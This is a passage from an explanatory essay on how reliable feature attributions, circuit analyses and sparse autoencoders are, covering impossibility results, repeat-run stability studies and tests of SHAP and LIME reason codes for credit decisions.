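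In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general among attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

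The theorem has two further conditions:

- The variable can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the baseline data lies outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any local behaviour we want to distinguish, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, we can choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and some model in the class will have both. It can behave as we like nearby and make up the difference further away, as model 2 does. So no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing at questions such as whether raising a variable would raise the prediction, or whether a small change would have any effect. In the language of statistics:

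specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's lowest rate of correct detections across all models that have the behaviour, and specificity is its lowest rate of correct rejections across all models that lack it. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each.

This is a worst-case result, and lenders don't choose their models at random from everything a neural network could represent. Many would reject model 2 because its risk falls as utilisation rises above 60%. A lender that forces risk to rise with utilisation knows the direction without running SHAP. But the problem also occurs in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of simple curves with one random coefficient and found that the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

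They then trained neural networks on real data, including a public set of credit applications. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably. The networks were small, and they did not test the boosted trees that many lenders use. Trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as written does not cover them, but steps could easily produce the ten predictions in the table above.

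The theorem does not rule out reliable answers in every case. If the model is linear, SHAP and most other methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the change is small enough, the gradient (the slope at the applicant's own position) is reliable, except in a tree, where the slope is zero almost everywhere. The theorem also does not cover how far a prediction lies from a baseline or how to divide that gap among the inputs. This is mainly what a US notice has to explain, so SHAP can still be useful for reason codes, but a lender should check a reason code before turning it into advice.

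Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. They show that n random checks of whether a variable matters near the applicant can avoid all false alarms and detect a real effect with a probability of:

1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect on the output worth detecting, δ is the size of the change in the variable, and L is a limit on how steeply the model's output can rise or fall. If L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a one-point effect from a five-point change. With ten variables changing together, it takes about 20,000 runs to pass 90%. A lender can run the model that many times for an important question, but an applicant who has only the notice cannot run it at all.

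### The same theorems applied to prompts

A language model also turns inputs into outputs, so its Shapley values depend on the choice of game, just as a loan model's do. For example, "Hong" is nearly always followed by "Kong" in ordinary text. We can separate the two words and run the model on text that hardly anyone would write, or keep them together and share the credit between them. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which is better.

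The impossibility theorem carries over less directly because it concerns variables that can change by small amounts, and a word cannot. The theorem can apply when researchers use integrated gradients on the lists of numbers that represent the words. With whole words, attributions can still be a poor guide to the effect of a change. In "never fails to impress", both "never" and "fails" had positive values, but removing either one made the review unfavourable. The proposed remedy works here too, since anyone who wants to know the effect of removing a word can remove it and run the model again.

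### Many circuits in one small network

All these results use only the model's inputs and outputs. Looking inside the model provides more evidence, but correlated concepts can be hard to tell apart there too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It might represent "doctor" or "male", and we can't tell which from examples like the training text. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased. To find out, we would need text that separates the two concepts, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, just as the lender needed a file in which the two flags differed.

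This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards for a good circuit are enough to single out one explanation. The test used a network so small that the researchers could list its possible circuits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

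A network can compute XOR using different algorithms that produce identical outputs. It might check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the results.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the consistent ways to read its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found about 536 per circuit, or roughly 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

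Some of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which a developer may not care about. But others describe different algorithms, and more information could not have ruled any of them out, because the researchers already had every weight in the network and could run every input. Their standards for an explanation accepted too many summaries of the same computation.

The median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, probably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many things, is more constrained than a toy network, but it is not direct evidence.

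Later work studied language models directly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can match a model's behaviour on the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some must produce nearly the same final activity. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, these small differences don't change the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

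Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were interchangeable, so any of them would have described what the model did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. A company that filed one of these with a regulator would have been reporting its analysts' choices as well as its model's behaviour.

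### When any algorithm fits any network

Interventions are the main advantage of internal access, and researchers often interpret them through causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activity has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Researchers use an alignment map to specify which activity matches which variable. The map rewrites a layer's activity as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. Researchers replace those numbers with their values from a different input, convert the list back into activity, and let the network finish. They then count how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

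Most researchers use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite pieces of text can.
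- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Some activity at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover that input, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and produce activity that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

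Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. One task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had a single internal variable that recorded the order of the names. A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The researchers scored the maps on held-out examples, so an ordinary check for overfitting would not have caught the problem.

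In a smaller network, linear maps seemed to show where certain information was, because they worked in the early layers and did much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. However, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

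### Restrictions that narrow the answer

Limiting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the match between linear maps and the model improved as the model's ability did, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. But this limit requires assuming that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Researchers have found some information that models store in other ways, and a linear map could miss it.

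Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also represent concepts as directions in the activity, so they rely on a similar assumption. They have one advantage over the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained to make particular interventions succeed. The transcoder behind the Dallas example was trained only to reproduce the model's computation on general text, before anyone proposed that the model was representing Texas. The successful swap of Texas for California was therefore better evidence than a successful intervention using those maps, though it did not rule out every other account.

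Méloux and colleagues found that considering only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it uses one extra neuron. A stricter standard would require researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of non-identifiability that need different remedies. Sometimes many explanations fit the data because researchers allow too many kinds of explanation, as with unrestricted maps, and limiting the kinds helps. At other times the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose two components each carry the fact that Dallas is in Texas. A circuit with either one gives the right answer, and switching off only one doesn't change the answer. A researcher who preferred smaller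 circuits would pick one arbitrarily. Switching off both would reveal the redundancy, and the best explanation would include both.

Researchers also have to choose the level of detail, because a network can have one correct description in terms of layers and another in terms of neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but one that doesn't help anyone understand the circuit.

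A unique explanation is not always necessary. Two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. Two circuits proposed for a harmless task can both be acceptable if they predict the same behaviour. The danger is that their predictions may match on every prompt tested and differ on others. Suppose a model refuses to answer a question about a toxic compound. It may have recognised the danger, or only the compound's name. Both explanations fit the refusal, but they predict different responses to a prompt that describes the compound without naming it. An auditor can run that prompt without first settling which circuit is the true one.

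## Repeat-run experiments: whether explanations stay the same

A proof can show that several explanations fit the same model, but not how often a lender or researcher will encounter this. To find out, researchers run the same explanation method many times and count how often the explanation changes. The changes have three common sources, and each needs its own experiment.

| Source of change | What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | What a change means |
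|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the method | The explanation software's random choices | Model and applicant | The explanation depends partly on chance |
| Retraining | The random seed used in training | Training data, settings and applicant | The new model may use different variables |
| Small changes in the input | The applicant's data, by a few per cent | Model | The model or the method is sensitive near this applicant |

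If an explanation changes between runs because of random sampling, that always points to a weakness in the explanation method. Changes with other causes may be correct. If a retrained model relies on different variables, its explanation should change. It should also change if an applicant's utilisation moves from 79% to 81% and the model has a step at 80%.

### Rerunning LIME on one applicant

LIME generates new, randomly altered copies of the applicant's data every time it runs, so two runs on the same applicant can fit different linear models. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how closely repeated runs agree and applied them to credit-risk data. Most of the researchers worked at the credit-information company CRIF.

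Their variables stability index compares the lists of variables that LIME selects. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of shared variables by the length of the list, then averages over all pairs. Suppose three runs give these lists.

| Run | Variables selected |
|---|---|
| 1 | Delinquency, utilisation, length of history, inquiries |
| 2 | Delinquency, utilisation, length of history, balance |
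| 3 | Delinquency, utilisation, inquiries, balance |

Every pair of runs shares three of four variables, so the index is fairly high at 75%, but no two runs would have given the applicant the same four reasons.

The coefficients stability index uses confidence intervals to check whether a variable gets statistically equal coefficients in different runs. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compared three versions of LIME on credit data from the scoring company FICO. The variables index was about the same for all three, but coefficient stability was 63% and 65% for two versions of the official software and 72% for the toolkit's own version. Even the most stable version often gave a variable a noticeably different weight when rerun.

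LIME also works poorly when a model has many variables. Visani and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble on 100 credit variables and found that LIME gave nearly all of them similarly small coefficients. With so many variables, the random copies are all about equally far from the applicant, so the weights no longer separate near copies from distant ones. Small random differences can easily reorder coefficients that are so close together.

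### Rerunning SHAP on one applicant

KernelSHAP fills in absent variables from a sample of background applicants, so a new sample can change the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with 100 randomly chosen background applicants. SHAP's official tutorials often use samples of that size. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for a neural network designed for tabular data.

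| Data set | Applicants tested | Different top three | Different leading variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 43% |

In the second data set, the leading variable changed at least once in five runs for 68% of applicants. The model had only ten variables and the software tried all 1,024 combinations of them, so the changes probably came from the choice of background applicants. Across several types of model, including boosted trees, and three ways of drawing the sample, the top three variables differed in 10% to 65% of comparisons.

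One applicant in German Credit had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, but the reasons kept changing.

| Input variable | Median attribution | Ranks in five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
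| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Two of the runs had no top-three variable in common. The median attributions of the first four variables were within 0.017 of each other, while the attribution for savings alone ranged from 0.028 to 0.065, so small shifts were enough to reorder the list. This case was unusual. For the median applicant in the same data, three variables stayed in the top three in at least four out of five runs.

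A validator who measures only the overall size of the changes in the attributions could easily miss the problem. When Hwang and colleagues used this measure, almost no pair of runs exceeded their benchmark for random variation. The changes showed up when they compared rankings, which is how a lender uses the numbers on a notice. Rankings were not always stable even when predictions were confident.

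### Retraining the loan model

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted tree models on the records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate. For each one, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values across accounts and ranked the 79 columns of data. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

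W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of columns. To get S, we add up each column's ranks across all the models, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the models rank the columns identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

The result was 0.9775, which is very high. Even at that value, a typical column among the 79 can move about three places from its average rank, and some columns moved much more than others. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The column for an eight-month payment delay in April, which applied to only two accounts, ranked last in all 100. But a column recording the use of revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

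The close attributions that Hwang and colleagues found may explain why the middle of Lin and Wang's ranking moved most, though Lin and Wang do not give a reason themselves. Suppose the two leading columns have scores of 40 and 30, and four in the middle have scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. A change of 0.4 can move a column from one end of the middle group to the other, but it does not change the order of the top two. Columns that almost no account uses have scores near zero in every model, so they stay at the bottom.

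These rankings cover the whole portfolio, so they reassure a validator more than an applicant. A variable that ranks 30th overall may be the main reason for one person's rejection. Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models and compared explanations for individuals. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did on the smaller data sets, and less on the larger ones. The researchers think models trained on little data vary more in what they learn.

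A lender has to give reasons from the model it used, so a notice can be accurate even if a retrained model would have produced different reasons. But an applicant may spend months acting on those reasons and then reapply after the lender has updated its model.

### Small changes in the applicant's file

Credit files contain rounding errors and out-of-date balances. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested whether errors of this size change the explanation. They took 100 applicants from German Credit, made 20 copies of each, and added random noise of about 3% to the numerical variables. They used exact TreeSHAP, so none of the change came from sampling. Their stability score is:

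score = 1 − (average weighted change in the attributions) / (weighted size of the original attributions)

The weights are proportional to 1/rank, so the top-ranked variable counts twice as much as the second. A score of 1 means the noise changed nothing, and the lowest possible score is 0.

| Model | Score with SHAP | Score with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.713 |
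| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.654 |

A random forest averages many separately trained trees, and the other three are boosted ensembles. LIME's own sampling noise probably contributes to its lower scores, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the changes in the file. The test may also have been too easy, because 13 of the 20 variables were categorical and received no noise.

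An applicant's reasons can change even when the score is high. Suppose two variables have attributions of 8.0 and 7.6, and a small change in the file swaps the two values. The score is about 0.95, but the leading reason has changed.

Sometimes the explanation changes because the prediction does. Văduva and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the random forest's scores overlapped with variation in how stable its predictions were. For the boosted models the overlap was only 11% to 20%, so their explanations often shifted while the predicted risk stayed about the same.

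### When defaults are rare

Most borrowers repay, which leaves a credit model with few defaults to learn from. One common response is SMOTE, which creates artificial defaulters by blending the records of real ones. Văduva and colleagues found that SMOTE changed none of the stability scores by more than 0.025 on the German Credit data, where 30% of applicants are bad risks. But in a more imbalanced data set on employees leaving their jobs, where only 16% had left, it reduced LightGBM's stability score from 0.936 to 0.700, even though the model's predictions improved slightly. A lender that rebalances its data should therefore retest the stability of its explanations as well as the model's accuracy.

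In the Give Me Some Credit data set, where SHAP's leading variable changed so often, only 6.7% of borrowers defaulted. A random sample of 100 would contain about seven defaulters but could easily contain four or nine, and that variation might shift the baseline. Hwang and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the imbalance caused the instability. The data sets also differed in size, variables and subject. A better test would take one large credit data set, remove defaulters in stages, and rerun the explanations at each stage.

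### What each remedy removes

The remedies work on different sources of change.

| Remedy | Random sampling | Retraining | Small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Exact TreeSHAP | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Averaging runs on one model | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Averaging several models | May reduce it | Reduces it | May reduce it |
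| Grouping correlated variables | May reduce it | Reduces swaps within a group | May reduce swaps within a group |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 applicants reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. With 100 background applicants, explaining 9,000 decisions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. With 1,600, each decision might take under three minutes. That is fast enough for a lender with 30 days to send a notice, but a validator studying a whole portfolio of that size may not want to wait more than two weeks.

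For LIME, a larger width also tends to make the results more stable, because more of the copies influence the fit. But the line then fits the model less closely near the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well there.

Exact TreeSHAP is the simplest way for lenders that use tree models to remove sampling noise. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at the bank Société Générale, reports that TreeSHAP and two sampling versions of SHAP gave the same ten leading variables on German Credit. A lender can therefore switch to TreeSHAP without getting a very different explanation. But TreeSHAP doesn't stop explanations from changing when the model is retrained or the file contains errors, as the scores under 3% noise show.

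If the software tries every combination of variables, averaging five SHAP runs with 100 background applicants each gives the same result as one run with all 500. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) instead averages attributions across three types of model, using several data sets, including one on home-equity credit. If one model predicts a different outcome from the other two, the method reverses the signs of that model's attributions before averaging. The results are preliminary, and the average doesn't describe any one of the models.

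This is a problem for a US notice, but a lender could solve it by averaging the predictions too. SHAP values for an average of several models equal the average of their separate SHAP values, if the baseline data and scale are the same. The explanation would then match the model that made the decision, and both would depend less on any one training seed.

Grouping related features can make explanations more stable. Suppose one trained model gives 30-day delinquency 6 points and 60-day delinquency 2, and a retrained model reverses them. The two features' rankings change, but delinquency as a whole gets 8 points both times. Grouping might have helped with the Taiwanese data, where Lin and Wang had split each month's repayment status into many yes-or-no columns. It does not help if retraining moves weight from delinquency to utilisation.

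A lender can also fix the random seed so that the software always returns the same explanation. This makes a report reproducible, which auditors need, but the chosen seed is still arbitrary. The lender should try other seeds before settling on one.

### Retraining sparse autoencoders

Retraining a sparse autoencoder changes the researchers' tool for describing the language model, but not the language model itself. Variation between autoencoder seeds is therefore more like the variation from choosing a new background sample in SHAP than the variation from retraining a loan model, which changes the model being explained.

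In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that used a sparsity penalty were more stable than those that kept a fixed number of the strongest features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 learned features, on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group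 almost never did.

The two studies used different language models, and Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders were eight times as large, so the studies don't give a single recurrence rate. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the learned features recur when the seed changes. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction error.

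### Whether the variation is harmless

Some of this variation may not matter. Suppose part of a model's activity varies in three dimensions. One autoencoder might describe it with three axes at right angles, and another might use tilted axes. Both sets of axes can describe every point, but a new axis pointing equally between the original three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so the matching rule would count it as a different learned feature.

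Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this. Their unstable learned features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activity in every run. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating an autoencoder's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

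This is a good reply to someone who wants to reconstruct a layer's activity, but a weaker one to an auditor who relies on a particular feature. A learned feature for requests about nerve agents would rarely be active in ordinary text, so removing it would have little effect on average, but it could still be crucial for the prompts the auditor cares about. If the feature appears with one seed but not another, an auditor using the second seed may never learn that it was missing.

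To make features more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the learned features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary autoencoder and reconstructed the activity almost as well. But keeping only the features that recur most often may discard the rare ones that an auditor is looking for. Some of the selected features also drifted towards less reproducible directions during training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

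### Rerunning the search for a circuit

Researchers search for circuits using a set of prompts, so the circuit they find can vary with the prompts they happen to sample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each. It compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. EAP-IG, a widely used gradient-based method, can find significantly different circuits when researchers resample the prompts. A new method, CEAP, found more consistent circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

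Settings can matter even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studied a version of Llama on the task of choosing a number greater than another. When one test changed how the method combined its scores across prompts and what activity it substituted for the original, the overlap with a typical circuit for the task fell to 0.086. If both circuits had 100 connections, they would share about 16. On another task, working out which person a sentence refers to, the circuits from two variants of the method had an overlap of only 0.071. Publishing either circuit without the settings would leave out much of what determined the result.

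Changing the wording of a task is closer to changing an applicant's file than to rerunning an explanation on the same file. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that models use distinct circuits for different sentence templates of the same task, so it recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. Mixing the templates might produce an average circuit that describes none of them well.

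Different circuits can be interchangeable, so low overlap doesn't always mean that a circuit is wrong. A more direct test is to find a circuit using one version of a task and check whether it reproduces the model's behaviour on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for 136 pairs of task versions. In seven pairs, each version's circuit failed on the other version. That count excludes any pairs in which only one circuit failed.

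### Stable explanations that are wrong

Rerunning an explanation usually takes little compute compared with training the model, and a validator can do it without knowing the correct explanation. For language models, the compute needed varies widely. Repeating a circuit search on a small model is easy, but Barez and colleagues report that training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model, took about 3,844 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Training a second set with a different random seed would double that. Retraining a frontier model to see whether its internal workings stay the same would take far too much compute for a routine check, so the effect of retraining remains largely untested.

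Stability across repeated runs is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background sample with 100 representative profiles chosen by a clustering method, and the explanations then hardly varied between runs. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. This happened because the clustered profiles gave SHAP a different baseline.

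Ayad and colleagues found a similar problem using artificial data in which they knew which variables mattered. In one group of tests, the outcome depended on only one of two variables. A local surrogate similar to LIME gave the most consistent explanations for similar cases, so a bank that chose its method by stability alone would have chosen it. But it gave the irrelevant variable about as much importance as the relevant one.

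Agreement between sparse autoencoders has the same limitation. If GPT-2 does not store some concept as a direction in its activity, all 96 autoencoders could miss it, and training another 96 would not reveal the mistake.

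## Comparative tests on loan models: whether the named reasons drove the decision

Rerunning an explanation method can show that its reasons change, but not whether they were right. Researchers have to test that on the loan model itself, by checking whether the variables a tool names account for the decision. Blattner and Spiess did this in their study with FinRegLab, published in 2022 and updated in July 2023. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of commercial tools under consumer lending rules.

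### Nine sets of reasons for the same 3,000 people

The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained four models on data from half of these people and gave them to seven companies that sell explanation tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They picked 3,000 applicants at random from those with a default risk above 10% according to the boosted ensemble, and asked the companies for four drivers of each rejection.

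Five of the companies supplied drivers, and the researchers ran four open-source versions themselves, for a total of nine tools. Six used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools ranked variables by signed value, so they named the ones that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two ranked by absolute value.

Suppose a tool attributes a rejection to late payments, high utilisation, a short history and many credit inquiries. The first test looks for another applicant who matches the rejected one as closely as possible on these four factors. If the model approves someone with the same four values, something outside the list must have mattered. If the tool is good, the model should therefore approve few of the matched applicants.

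The second test improves the four drivers and runs the model again. The researchers moved each numerical variable one standard deviation in the favourable direction, keeping it within the range found in the data. If the drivers matter, the predicted risk should fall more than when four randomly chosen variables change in the same way.

The table gives the averages for the complex models.

| Result | SHAP, ranked by signed value | LIME | Random variables |
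|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applicants approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Rejected applicants who reach approval | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Comparisons in which the tool beat random variables on the second test | 100% | 56% | n/a |

Signed SHAP clearly did best, and LIME was barely better than picking variables at random. But even the best tool got only 15% of the rejected applicants approved. A 4-point fall in risk takes an applicant from 40% to 36%, which is still far above the threshold.

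### Why the sign mattered

When variables are ranked by absolute value, the list can include one that helped the applicant, as it did with balance in the Wells Fargo example. If that variable is a long credit history, matching on it selects other people with long histories, whom the model is more likely to approve. In the second test, an already favourable variable leaves little to improve, so it wastes one of the four places on the list.

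In the main version of that test, the researchers also flipped every yes-or-no variable, even when this made the applicant's file worse, for example by adding a bankruptcy. One tool that ranked SHAP values by absolute size raised the logistic regression's average predicted risk by 8 points. But a second version of the test skipped harmful changes and gave similar overall results, so the flips do not fully explain why some tools did badly.

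The averages imply that the model approved about 19% of the matched applicants when SHAP tools ranked by absolute value, compared with 4% when they ranked by signed value. Much of the difference between good and bad tools therefore came from this ranking choice. It also makes the comparison with LIME less clear, because two of the three LIME tools ranked by absolute value.

LIME did much better on the logistic regression. In the second test, it lowered the average predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for signed SHAP, though it still did worse in the first. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's linear approximation suits a simpler model. The second test also measures what happens when a variable changes, which is closer to what LIME is designed to estimate, whereas SHAP measures the distance from a baseline.

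### How correlated variables affect the tests

Correlated inputs make the first test easier to pass. The lender in the earlier example has late-payment flags from two bureaus that always agree, and its model reads only flag A. A tool that named flag B would pass, because anyone who matches on flag B also matches on flag A. The tool would still fail the second test, since changing flag B doesn't affect the model's output.

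But the second test can make a correct reason look weak. If a model splits mortgage delinquency into three variables that each add 3 points of risk, improving one removes only 3 of the 9 points. Blattner and Spiess think this helps explain why the best tools did well on the first test but produced only small changes in the second.

The researchers tested whether the tools could distinguish between closely related variables by replacing each driver with the variable most correlated with it and repeating the second test. Signed SHAP's original drivers lowered the risk more than the replacements did in every comparison, and LIME's did so in 56%. Beating correlated variables is stronger evidence than beating random ones, which is fairly easy when many of the 652 variables hardly matter. A still harder benchmark would be a list of four generally important variables, the same for every applicant.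 A tool that could not beat that list would provide little information about the individual applicant.

The two tests can also disagree when no variables are correlated. Imagine a lender that rejects anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or three late payments, and an applicant who has both. Naming only the bankruptcy passes the first test, because the lender rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy. It fails the second, because without the bankruptcy, the late payments would still be enough for a rejection.

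Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test they use as an example checks whether the selected inputs are enough to support the prediction, and another checks whether the prediction weakens without them. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the choice of test. In the bankruptcy example, the bankruptcy is a true reason to give in a US notice, but an applicant who wants to be approved needs to know about both problems.

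### How often the tools agreed

Two tools can each name relevant variables and still give an applicant different reasons. The table shows the average number of the four drivers that a pair of tools had in common. In the last column, two variables count as the same if they fall into the same one of 14 categories, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency.

| Pairs compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, grouped |
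|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP tools | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME tools | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| All pairs | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Blattner and Spiess conclude that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears once they account for related variables. The grouped figures support this only in part, because signed SHAP tools still disagreed on nearly half of the drivers. Some of the increase in agreement is also due to chance, since two tools choosing at random from 14 equally common categories would share about one driver in four.

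On the complex models, the drivers that signed SHAP tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs of variables. The average for LIME tools was 13, so LIME tools that disagreed were not just listing different versions of the same reason.

### Reasons that do not lead to approval

The researchers also asked the companies for a realistic set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, although the law does not require this information. They suggested limiting each set to four changes but let the companies propose more.

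| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved, on average | Most successful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100%, with 4 changes |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 100%, with 4 changes |
| Boosted ensemble | 62 | 36% | 98%, with 235 changes |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 73%, with 538 changes |

No applicant could follow a list of 235 changes, but the short lists had problems too. For the tool that got every applicant approved by the logistic regression, 52% of the proposed changes were larger than any change the researchers had seen over a year in the data. For roughly a third of applicants, the changes a company proposed involved none of the variables it had named as reasons.

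The sample includes applicants far above the threshold, which makes the task look harder than it would be for people who narrowly missed approval. The tests also change one variable at a time, while in real life paying off a card would improve several at once.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied the same problem with decision rules simple enough to work out every reason exactly. The rules covered computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a denial. A language model correctly told them about the assets. If they had reduced their assets and reapplied, the housing authority would have turned them down again because of the home.

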